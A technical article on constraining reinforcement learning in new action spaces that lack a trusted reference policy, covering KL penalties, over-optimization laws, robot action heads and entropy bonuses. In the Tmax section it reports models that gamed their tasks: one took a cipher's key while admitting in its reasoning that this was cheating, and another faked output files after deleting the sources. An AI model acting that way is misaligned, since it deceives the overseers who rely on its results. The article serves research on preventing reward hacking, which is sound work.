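# Limiting Reinforcement Learning in New Action Spaces Without a Trusted Reference Policy

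## What the KL penalty does and what is missing in a new action space

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely by changing the policy, which is the probability distribution over actions that the system follows in each situation. The action space is the set of outputs the policy can choose from, such as tokens (words and pieces of words) for a language model, motor commands for a robot, or tool calls for a model with access to software.

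A reward function rarely matches its designers' goal exactly. Someone who wants traffic to flow might reward a driving system for the average speed of the cars. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how such a system could learn to block highway on-ramps. Average speed is a proxy reward, a quantity that training optimizes but that only approximates what people want. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward while the true objective stays the same or gets worse.

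The standard safeguard in language-model training is the KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually a fixed earlier version of the same model. If people know that the earlier model ordinarily behaves acceptably, they have a trusted reference, and a policy that stays near it has few strange ways to score well. Problems arise when training opens an action space for which nobody has such a model.

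### The objective and its optimum

The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies in the same situation,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

which is the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to actions drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies are zero nats apart. A policy that always takes an action to which the reference gives one chance in two is 0.69 nats away; if the reference gives that action one chance in a thousand, the figure is 6.9. Nobody sums over every possible reply of a language model. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, gives the usual shortcut: sample text from the current model, look up the log-probability of each sampled token under both models, and subtract.

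Training then maximizes

E[R] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where R is the proxy reward, E is the average over actions drawn from π, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual motive: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors of the reward model.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms fit inside one average over actions from π, namely R(a) − β·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log( π(a) / [π_ref(a)·exp(R(a)/β)] ). The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all actions, so divide it by its sum Z; this shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. What remains is a KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions coincide. The optimal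 policy is therefore

π⋆(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. As the penalty coefficient β decreases, the policy goes from nearly matching the reference to concentrating probability on the highest-reward actions. Any action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, regardless of its reward.

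### One useful action and one exploit

Suppose a useful action has a proxy reward of 0.7 and a reference probability of 0.5. An exploit has a proxy reward of 1.0, because the reward function is wrong about it, and a reference probability of 0.001. Let β be 0.1. Z cancels when one optimal probability is divided by another, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show in a paper on training image generators, so

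π⋆(exploit) / π⋆(useful) = (0.001/0.5) × exp((1.0 − 0.7)/0.1) = 0.002 × 20.1 ≈ 0.04.

The reward multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the useful action by twenty, and the reference policy divides it by five hundred, so the exploit ends up about 0.04 times as likely as the useful action.

If the reference policy instead gives both actions the same probability, the first factor becomes 1, and the exploit is about 20 times as likely as the useful action, with the same reward function and β.

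The KL penalty holds back an exploit only because the reference already makes that exploit rare, and raising β cannot supply that information. With the trusted reference, the exploit overtakes the useful action only when β falls below about 0.048, so there is a range of safe settings. With equal reference probabilities, no setting is safe, because the exploit is exp(0.3/β) times as likely as the useful action, and this ratio is above 1 for every β. Raising β to 1 lowers the ratio to 1.35, but the penalty then also prevents the policy from learning most of what the reward could have taught about useful behavior.

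### What the penalty protects

People credit the KL penalty with several benefits that are easy to confuse, and a replacement may provide only one of them.

One benefit of the KL penalty is that it keeps behavior where the reward is accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains why for reward models, which are networks that predict human preferences. A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons between pairs of answers from an initial model, so it is reliable, if at all, on answers like those. A policy that stays near the initial model keeps producing such answers.

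That argument needs a well-behaved reference, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes explicit for rewards that come from automatic checkers. Closeness to the reference bounds the change in the probability of hacking, so that probability is small only if the reference's own rate of hacking is small too. By a standard inequality, two distributions K nats apart can differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability of any event, which is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats. If the reference hacks one time in a thousand, the policy hacks at most about 10% of the time, but if the reference hacks half the time, the bound is 60%.

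The penalty also preserves skills. Training on one task can damage performance on others, and Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the initial and final policies with an R² of 0.96. The fit is more surprising because they measured the divergence only on data from the new task. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) isolates this function. Its penalty compares the policy with the fixed initial model, but only on tokens whose advantage (how much better or worse than expected they scored) is exactly zero. This design can retain old behavior, but it does almost nothing directly to limit exploits, because an exploit is by definition behavior that the reward reinforces, and the penalty is off for those tokens.

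The KL penalty also helps preserve variety. If several actions earn the same reward, a policy that mixes them scores the same under the unpenalized objective as one that always repeats a single action. In the closed-form solution with the penalty, tied actions keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference. He and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment with a generator that starts from a mixture of clusters, several of them highly rewarded. With a small β, the generator collapsed onto few clusters; with a large β, it stayed so close to its starting point that reward did not rise.

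### Collapse and exploitation are different failures

"Collapse" covers at least three events in this literature: loss of diversity, loss of earlier skills, and loss of stable training, where reward suddenly drops. All three are distinct from exploitation, since a policy can hack its reward in many different ways during a stable run, and another can converge on a single answer that happens to be correct.

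*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports both training collapse and reward hacking. Training collapsed easily without the KL penalty, and a penalty coefficient β as small as 0.0001 fixed this. The model was supposed to reason before answering, but it sometimes satisfied the format check with an empty reasoning block followed by an answer. A length bonus led it to produce extra empty blocks.

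For rewards on the scale of the worked example, a β of 0.0001 multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(3000) at the optimum, which no realistic reference probability could offset. A finite training run stops far short of the optimum, so this factor doesn't predict what the model would do. But even if the KL penalty helped stability, it was too small to outweigh the reward from exploits.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, met the same two problems while training language models to work in a computer terminal with the KL coefficient at zero. Training often became unstable and collapsed after 300 steps. The remedies were mostly engineering: higher numerical precision in the output layer, larger groups of attempts per task, and more reliable sandboxes, which could make the difference between a collapse at step 300 and smooth training to step 1,000. None of these remedies addresses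 exploitation. A light check of the finished 9-billion-parameter model found two clear cases. In one, the model had to break a cipher but instead imported the cipher's internal key. It described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the source documents, created placeholders with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. The benchmark scored both attempts zero.

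### Where the reference goes missing

A new action space can lack a trusted reference for different reasons, and it matters which one applies.

The clearest case is an untrained output head, a layer that maps a network's internal state to a new set of outputs. An older model that could not produce those outputs gives them probability zero, so a KL penalty against that model would forbid the new actions altogether. The head's own starting distribution could serve as the reference instead, but it reflects random initial weights. If it is close to uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, and the exploit is not rare under the reference, as in the example with equal probabilities.

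With a new tool interface, the problem is harder to see. A language model writes its tool calls as text, so the old model already assigns a probability to every possible call and the KL term can be computed, but nobody has checked those probabilities. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes interfaces through which a model creates sub-agents and delegates tasks to them. During training the sub-agents stay frozen, and reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrating model. An earlier model's probability for a certain way of splitting up a project reflects whatever its training text happened to contain, so it could be low for an excellent delegation and high for a careless one. An unvetted reference can therefore be worse than a uniform one. If the reference probabilities in the worked example are swapped, so that the exploit has 0.5 and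 the useful action 0.001, the exploit becomes about 10,000 times as likely as the useful action.

Continuous actions bring a further complication. A policy over them has probability densities, and the penalty for a deviation depends on how noisy the policy is, which is an engineering choice. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ². Moving the center by 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. A continuous action space can still have a reference policy. He et al. treat each denoising step of an image generator as an action that produces the next, slightly cleaner image, and the pretrained generator supplies a reference distribution for every step. A robot controller that starts from random weights has no comparable reference. Latent reasoning, in which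 a model passes vectors to itself in place of written words, is harder still. An ordinary language model computes its internal vectors deterministically, so there is no distribution to compare with until someone adds noise, and people cannot read the vectors to judge which ones are acceptable.

A trusted reference policy need not be good at the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that a KL penalty can yield a strong policy when the reference performs well enough, but they study tasks where no high-performing reference exists. They still assume a safe, mediocre reference, built from rules of thumb or taken from a policy already in use, and compare its behavior with that of the trained policy to find errors in the reward. A clumsy reference that never blocks an on-ramp is still very useful, but in the cases above even that may not exist.

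### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxy score while tracking the gold score.

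The gold score first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and A and B as constants fitted to the data, the curves were

- d·(A − B·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- d·(A − B·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Over-optimization is the stage beyond the peak, where more proxy reward brings less true reward. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain in true reward falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, this happens at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

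Nearly all the reinforcement-learning runs in the paper had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted much like early stopping, which is less than its reputation suggests. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also doubt that KL divergence fairly measures optimization across methods, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior while adding few nats.

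Even if the penalty is only a way of stopping early, a missing reference still matters. Early stopping worked in those experiments because each run began with a model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so a policy stopped at any point before the peak was at least as good as that model. A policy that begins with a random head has to change a lot before it does anything useful, so stopping its training early yields a useless policy.

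Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make it possible to put rough numbers on that distance. They ask how large a KL budget K a reward model can support if it learned from M comparisons, and derive a ceiling on the gain over the base policy of

σ·√( 2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards across answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the square-root law fitted with an R² between 97% and 99%. The KL budget worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling that number adds about 0.7 nats.

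If one in a million random outputs from an untrained head is competent, concentrating on the competent ones takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence. Even with p at its most generous value of 1, 300,000 comparisons keep the reward reliable only up to about 13.3 nats, so the policy passes that limit before it has improved on mere competence. Those comparisons involve at most 600,000 outputs, and quite possibly none of them was competent. The theory assumes independent, bell-shaped rewards, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. But whatever the exact figures, a poor starting distribution uses up the room in which the reward is reliable.

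### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Several laboratories have stopped penalizing distance from a reference policy when a rule or a program checks the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, removes the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage covers mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, and some of its pass-or-fail verdicts come from judge models rather than strict rules.

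When the reward is a learned model of human preference, implementations normally still include the KL penalty. Lambert calls it the most popular form of regularization in most such implementations as of 2026. Ackermann and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

Agent training has moved furthest from using a KL penalty to a reference. In *Lecture 10*, a talk on the same material, Lambert lists GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 and Tmax as recipes without one. In Tmax, which Lambert co-authored, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe set it to zero. Lambert explains that long episodes with many tool calls break down for a different reason, a mismatch between the policy that generated the data and the policy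 being trained. The newer safeguards target this mismatch. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the objective for Kimi K1.5 and K2 does contain a log ratio to another policy, but training periodically replaces that policy with a more recent version. This limits how fast the trained policy changes, but not how far it can move in total.

Other parts of these recipes perform some of the penalty's functions. GLM-5's final training stage recovers lost skills by using checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. Its training signal is the log ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, which is the same comparison the KL penalty uses, but applied after the skills have been lost.

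The case for dropping the penalty depends on the checker being accurate. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This is hard to dispute for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but less certain for agents. Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their 14,601 automatically generated terminal tasks. It judged that 76.4% had checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that a further 10.9% leaked the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on a small terminal benchmark from 59.8 to 65.6. A new tool interface usually comes with new checkers of this kind.

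Even without the KL penalty, these recipes still start from a capable pretrained model. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to where it began, even when there is no penalty. The old policy therefore still shapes the result as the starting point, although it is no longer part of the objective. An untrained head does not provide such a starting point.

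## Attaching an untrained output head

To make a pretrained model control a robot, engineers usually keep most of the model, called the backbone, and attach a new output head with random weights. The only earlier version they can then freeze as a reference policy for the new actions is the head before its first update.

### What the head does before training

A softmax head, the usual choice for discrete actions, gives each action a score w_a·h, where h is the feature vector from the backbone and w_a is that action's row of weights. The action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. With small weights, every score is near zero and the distribution is close to uniform. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation s across many actions, the KL divergence between the distribution and uniform is about s²/2 nats, which is 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.00005 at s =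 0.01. Any remaining preferences among actions depend on the random seed used to initialize the weights.

For continuous actions the common choice is a Gaussian head, which outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. Small weights put the mean near zero in every situation, and zero is simply the command that the engineers' scaling placed in the middle of the range. A KL penalty against a frozen copy with spread σ₀ comes to

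log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

The penalty increases with changes in the policy's spread and with the squared size of its commands, whether a command sets a cup on a shelf or knocks it off. Penalizing large movements may be useful on a real robot, but it provides no information about which movements people would accept.

Many recent robots use a flow-matching head, which turns Gaussian noise into an action through a series of steps that the network predicts. If the untrained network predicts steps near zero, the noise comes out almost unchanged, and the starting policy is again a Gaussian around an arbitrary center.

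In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested a reference of this kind on five simulated bodies learning to move. One of the regularizers they tried was a KL term between the policy and a fixed Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one. It gave no significant help except on HalfCheetah, where every constraint they tried helped and the strictness of the constraint hardly mattered. They suspect that the extra term was redundant because their training algorithm already limits the size of each update. They scored agents on the training reward, so they measured the term's effect on learning speed but did not test whether it limits exploitation of the reward.

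### Choosing the starting point

The same study trained more than 250,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, and the initial policy mattered more than the researchers expected. The study recommends making the weights of the last policy layer 100 times smaller than usual, which alone raised performance on the hardest body, Humanoid, by 66%. For actions scaled between −1 and 1, an initial spread of about 0.5 worked best on every body but one. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar, widely used software default that scales the policy's last layer by 0.01 and leaves the last layer of the value network, which predicts future reward, at 1.

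The recommended starting head produces nearly the same action distribution whatever the robot observes. This makes it a good place to begin learning but a very poor reference for acceptable behavior, which depends on the situation.

Action bounds also shape the starting policy. A Gaussian policy can output commands beyond a motor's limits, so engineers either clip the excess or pass the output through a smooth function such as tanh. With limits at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, clipping puts 32% of the probability exactly at the limits; with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is under 5%. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) shows the same concentration at the limits for a wide, unbounded policy. A frozen copy of such a head would give full-force commands some of the highest probability of any action. Andrychowicz and colleagues found tanh slightly better than clipping overall,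 and 30% better on HalfCheetah, though they think the smaller initial actions may explain most of the difference.

None of these settings lasts through training. In *Reinforcement learning with experience replay and adaptation of action dispersion* (2022), the logarithm of the learned spread settled close to −1.2 from every starting value tried. A small initial spread therefore makes the first attempts gentler but doesn't limit where training ends up.

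### How a random head damages the backbone

Training normally updates the backbone through the head, so the head's random weights decide which way the features move. For a softmax head, one sampled action a with advantage A pushes the features in the direction

A · ( w_a − Σ_b π(b)·w_b ),

the chosen action's weights minus the average weights. While the rows are random, so is the direction. If the weights are exactly zero, nothing reaches the backbone on the first step, but the head soon grows and the backbone begins to move with it.

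Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out the consequences for supervised learning. In their model a feature matrix B turns an input x into features, and a head v turns those into a prediction v·Bx. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

−2 · (y − v·Bx) · v xᵀ,

where y is the correct answer. Every update to B is a multiple of xᵀ, so features change only along directions present in the training inputs and stay as they were in all others. The head meanwhile adapts to the changed features. On an unfamiliar input it then receives features of the old kind, which it no longer fits. Kumar and colleagues prove that early stopping does not solve this, because training never passes through a point that does well on the unfamiliar inputs. The proof covers a head that starts at zero as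 well as a random one, so shrinking the last layer is no cure either.

On ten image-classification datasets, training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data. Training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat training the whole network from the start by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

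Robot training uses this head-only warm-up to varying degrees. *A1* (2026) describes a mild version for an open robot model, freezing the language-model backbone for the first 1,000 of 200,000 steps and giving the head a learning rate ten times higher after that. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) go much further in *APT*, pretraining the whole action module on images and movements, without language, against a frozen backbone. They reason that each robot recording pairs hundreds of images with a single instruction, so a randomly initialized head learns to act on the images and ignore the instruction, and its gradients then damage the backbone's language ability.

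In a comparison of warm-up with the other common remedy, blocking the head's gradients, most of the gain came from warm-up. On a simulated pick-and-place test with unseen objects, joint training from a random head succeeded 56% of the time, blocking the gradients 58%, and warm-up followed by joint training 84%. When the surroundings were also unseen, joint training succeeded 34% of the time, blocking 40%, warm-up 58%, and warm-up combined with blocking 62%.

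### Stopping the gradient

Blocking the head's gradients is called knowledge insulation in robotics. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence developed it in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) for vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. A smaller flow-matching module, the action expert, uses attention to read the internal state of the backbone, a pretrained vision-language model. Attention compares the expert's queries Q with the backbone's keys K and uses the resulting weights to mix the backbone's values V. Insulation replaces K and V with sg(K) and sg(V), where the stop-gradient operator sg returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The expert still receives the same keys and values, but the gradient of the flow loss with respect to every backbone weight is zero,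 as *FineART* (2026) sets out layer by layer.

The backbone still has to learn from robot data. Driess and colleagues found that freezing it gave 0% success because the pretrained features lacked what the tasks required. They train the backbone to predict the same movements as discrete tokens, alongside ordinary vision-language data, and consider the gradient stop sensible only when the backbone has this substitute training signal.

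When a robot had to put named items in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, the method beat every alternative tested, and the versions that let the expert's gradients through had trouble following instructions. π0, an earlier model without insulation or action tokens, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. A version without the gradient stop that kept the vision-language data also followed instructions well on several tasks, so the gradient stop does not explain all of the results. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the method scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so their ranges overlap.

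An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, found a stronger effect with a different kind of head that predicts where the gripper will next touch something. The robot succeeded on 93.1% of simulated tasks without the head, 85.5% when the head's gradients reached the backbone and 96.2% when they did not. Using random initial weights instead of zeros for the connection carrying the head's features back to the action expert improved results by 2.0 to 2.7 points. A connection that started at zero stayed too small to have a meaningful effect, so the advice to start small does not apply to every new part.

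Two works from 2026 complicate the view in a recent survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), that insulation is the remedy for an untrained expert. In real-robot tests, the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that stopping the gradient left the action expert underfitted, with slower convergence and a higher final loss. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the gradient stop and the action tokens independently, with vision-language data in every condition. The results below come from simulated driving and two robot-arm models, with all parts trained together from the start.

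| Training condition | Driving, route progress | π0.5 re-implementation, task progress | MolmoAct2, task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stopped, action tokens | 0.600 | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Gradient flows, action tokens | 0.703 | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Gradient stopped, no action tokens | 0.425 | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Gradient flows, no action tokens | 0.601 | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Letting the expert's gradient into the backbone helped in every pair, and helped most where the backbone had no other way to learn about actions. Warming up the expert by training it alone first lowered the best driving result from 0.703 to 0.625. Each condition is a single training run, so the small gaps could be noise, but the large ones are less likely to be. Insulating the backbone from the expert's gradients is probably worthwhile when nothing else protects it. Vision-language data already provides much of that protection,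 and where it is present, the expert's gradients can do more good than harm.

Those experiments all use imitation, whereas *Z-1* (2026), by the Zioneer Robot Team, uses reinforcement learning. By default it freezes the backbone and trains only the action expert on the reward, with no KL term. For tasks where the robot fails because it misjudges what it sees, the team also unfreezes the backbone. Average success over 24 simulated kitchen tasks rose by 13.2 points to 80.6%. Freezing was workable here because both parts had already learned from robot demonstrations, so the action expert was far from untrained when reinforcement learning began.

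### A KL penalty on the old outputs only

A model with a new head usually still has its old one. A vision-language model, for example, can still produce text, and a trusted reference exists for text. Engineers can therefore apply the KL penalty to the old outputs and train the new head without a penalty.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, do this under the name Knowledge Matching. Their backbone first learns to write out subtasks and movements as discrete tokens. They adapt it to the target robot, freeze a copy as the reference, and attach a flow-matching head for fast continuous control. Training then minimizes

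L_flow + α · Σ KL( p_policy(token) ‖ p_ref(token) ),

where the sum runs over positions in the token sequence, L_flow is the new head's error in reproducing demonstrated movements, and α sets the strength of the anchor. Unlike insulation, this lets the new head's gradients into the backbone and charges for them only to the extent that they change its token predictions.

In the ablation, Knowledge Matching scored 97.2% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 96.2% for unrestricted fine-tuning and 88.3% for insulation. On a real robot handling unfamiliar objects, Knowledge Matching scored 70%, unrestricted fine-tuning 60% and insulation 65%. Knowledge Matching's lead over insulation on LIBERO is large, but its lead over unrestricted fine-tuning amounts to about 20 more successes in 2,000 simulated trials and two more in 20 real-robot trials. These results are consistent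 with the idea that the anchor preserves general skills, but they don't establish it.

What the penalty leaves out is easiest to see from the chain rule for KL divergence. Over tokens and movements together,

KL(both) = KL(tokens) + E[ KL(movements given tokens) ].

Knowledge Matching keeps the first term and drops the second because the new head provides no trusted reference for it. If the backbone's features already distinguish the exploit in the earlier worked example from the useful action, training can teach the head to choose the exploit every time while leaving the backbone unchanged and the penalty at exactly zero. Raising α does not prevent this, because the penalty does not depend on the head's weights. If the exploit needs features that the backbone lacks, learning them may add some nats to the penalty, but the same penalty applies to a useful action that needs new features.

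Well-preserved text also doesn't show that the movements are sound. Hancock and colleagues' driving models write a short rationale before the expert steers. When the backbone was trained first, without action tokens, letting the expert's gradients into it made the predicted paths more accurate, but the rationales passed an automatic judge slightly less often (61.3%, compared with 63.0% when the gradients were blocked).

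CLAP's tokenizer can turn a continuous movement into tokens that the frozen reference can score, so the reference could provide a fuller anchor by scoring the new head's movements. Zhang and colleagues do not do this, and a truly new kind of action could not be translated into tokens this way. The omission is fairly harmless in CLAP because the head learns by copying demonstrations. If a proxy reward replaced L_flow, the token penalty would stay unchanged while the head learned whatever movements earned the most reward.

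## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for staying random, and engineers can apply one to any head that outputs probabilities, even one they attached a minute ago. The entropy of a policy π over n actions is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · ln π(a).

With an entropy bonus, training maximizes E[R] + α·H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy and the coefficient α, also known as the temperature, is the reward per nat of entropy. Entropy ranges from zero, for a policy that always takes the same action, to ln n, for a policy that gives n actions equal probability. This maximum is 0.69 nats for two actions and 11.5 nats for 100,000, a typical size for a language model's vocabulary. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces entropy bonuses to 1991 and notes that several standard algorithms for games and robotics use them.

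### A KL penalty toward uniform choice

The bonus seems to need no reference policy, but it contains one. Let u be the uniform policy, which gives each of the n actions a probability of 1/n. Putting u into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π‖u) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / (1/n) )
= Σ π(a) · ln π(a) + ln n
= ln n − H(π).

For a policy π over n actions, α·H(π) = α·ln n − α·KL(π‖u), where u is the uniform policy. Since α·ln n is the same for every policy, maximizing reward plus the entropy bonus α·H(π) is the same as maximizing reward minus a KL penalty with u as the reference policy.

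The best policy follows from the earlier closed-form solution by replacing every reference probability with 1/n:

π⋆(a) = exp(R(a)/α) / Z.

Only the reward now distinguishes one action from another. The same was true in the worked example with equal reference probabilities, where the exploit was more likely than the useful action at every setting.

The equivalence assumes a fixed number of decisions, but a language model can vary the length of its answers. Summed over all tokens, the bonus equals a KL penalty toward uniform choice plus a reward of α·ln n per token, so the model can get more reward by writing longer answers. Dividing the bonus by the length of the answer removes this incentive.

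An untrained softmax head starts near maximum entropy, where the gradient of the entropy bonus is close to zero. The bonus therefore has little effect until training makes some actions more likely than others, and it then pushes the policy back toward its near-uniform starting distribution.

### The result depends on how actions are encoded

A policy is uniform only relative to a list of actions, and the engineers who build the interface choose that list. Example 24 in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how much this can matter. One action leads to a sound state, where the observed reward is correct and slightly below 1. All the other actions lead to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0.

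Take 100 actions, a reward of 0.9 in the sound state and a temperature of 0.1. Each action that leads to the corrupt state is exp((1 − 0.9)/0.1) = 2.72 times as likely as the sound action. There are 99 of them, so the policy ends up in the corrupt state with probability

99 × 2.72 / (99 × 2.72 + 1) ≈ 99.6%.

If only one action led to each state, the figure would be 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, with the same rewards, states and temperature.

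Raising the temperature helps only in the two-action version, where it lowers the probability of the corrupt state toward 50%. With 100 actions, the probability never falls below 99%, which is what purely random choice gives. Everitt and colleagues draw the same conclusion about ε-greedy policies, which usually take the action that looks best and otherwise pick one at random. A quantilizer that samples from high-reward states instead of actions would choose each state half the time.

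The general rule is simple. If m different actions lead to the same outcome with reward R, the probability of that outcome is proportional to

m · exp(R/α) = exp( (R + α·ln m) / α ).

Having m encodings therefore has the same effect as an extra reward of α·ln m. In the example this is 0.46, while the two observed rewards differ by only 0.1. The effect can also be benign. If 99 actions led to the sound state and one to the corrupt state, the policy would choose the sound state 97% of the time.

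In many tool interfaces, some calls have many equivalent forms because they accept optional arguments in any order or a free-text comment, while calls with a fixed format have only one. An entropy bonus favors the calls with more forms, whether or not people would approve of what those calls do. For future work, Shen suggests removing redundant actions or grouping similar ones when computing entropy. Someone would then have to decide which actions are equivalent, which takes less knowledge of the new action space than a trusted policy does, but still takes some.

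### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over a probability density p, giving the differential entropy, −∫ p(a)·ln p(a) da. A density is a probability per unit, so the entropy depends on the unit. Multiplying all actions by c adds ln|c| to the entropy. For example, expressing a robot's movement along one axis in millimeters instead of meters adds 6.9 nats to the entropy of every policy without changing what any of them does. This shift is harmless with a fixed α because it is the same for all policies. It matters if the training algorithm steers toward a target entropy, because a target that suits one unit is wrong for another.

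A nonlinear change of scale changes the behavior that an entropy bonus encourages. Suppose a gripper can apply a force of 1 to 100 newtons. A policy that is uniform over force exceeds 10 newtons 91% of the time. If the action is instead the logarithm of the force, a uniform policy exceeds 10 newtons half the time. The entropy bonus therefore pushes the same gripper toward different behavior depending on how the engineers parameterized the action.

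Another weakness of Gaussian heads is that their entropy, ½·ln(2πeσ²), depends on the spread σ but not the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this exact formula makes the bonus easy to implement. The bonus keeps commands noisy around the mean but does not limit the mean itself, whereas a KL penalty against a frozen Gaussian head at least penalizes large commands. If the actions have no limits, no uniform distribution caps the entropy, and each doubling of the spread adds another 0.69α to the bonus. If engineers fix the noise, as they may for a policy over latent vectors, the entropy is constant, so the bonus has no effect on training.

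### Exploration

The main argument for an entropy bonus is that it keeps a policy exploring. Policy-gradient methods reinforce the best actions they have sampled, so if a better action has not come up, they may settle on a mediocre one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that REINFORCE, the most basic of these methods, can become nearly deterministic too early and then keep reinforcing its first choices. Shen puts this as an inequality. For a softmax policy with expected reward V,

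‖∇V‖ ≤ 2·H(π).

As the policy's entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient, and learning stops, whether or not the policy is good. A language model could get stuck after learning to format its answers correctly but before learning to get them right. An entropy bonus keeps the policy sampling alternatives, so training may find and reinforce better ones.

The exploration that an entropy bonus encourages is useful in a new action space, where nobody knows in advance which actions are good. Shen describes large gains from the bonus in robotics and games, where the numbers of actions and steps are each typically at most in the hundreds. But the same exploration also finds exploits, and the bonus doesn't distinguish them from useful discoveries.

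### Robustness to wrong rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) give a more direct argument that entropy protects against bad rewards. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, they proved that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is robust to an adversary who changes the rewards within a certain budget.

The core of the argument fits a single decision. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of action a, so that the true reward is R(a) − Δ(a). Define a distribution q with probabilities proportional to exp(Δ(a)/α). A KL divergence is never negative, and writing out KL(π‖q) ≥ 0 gives

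E[R − Δ] ≥ E[R] + α·H(π) − α·ln Σ exp(Δ(a)/α).

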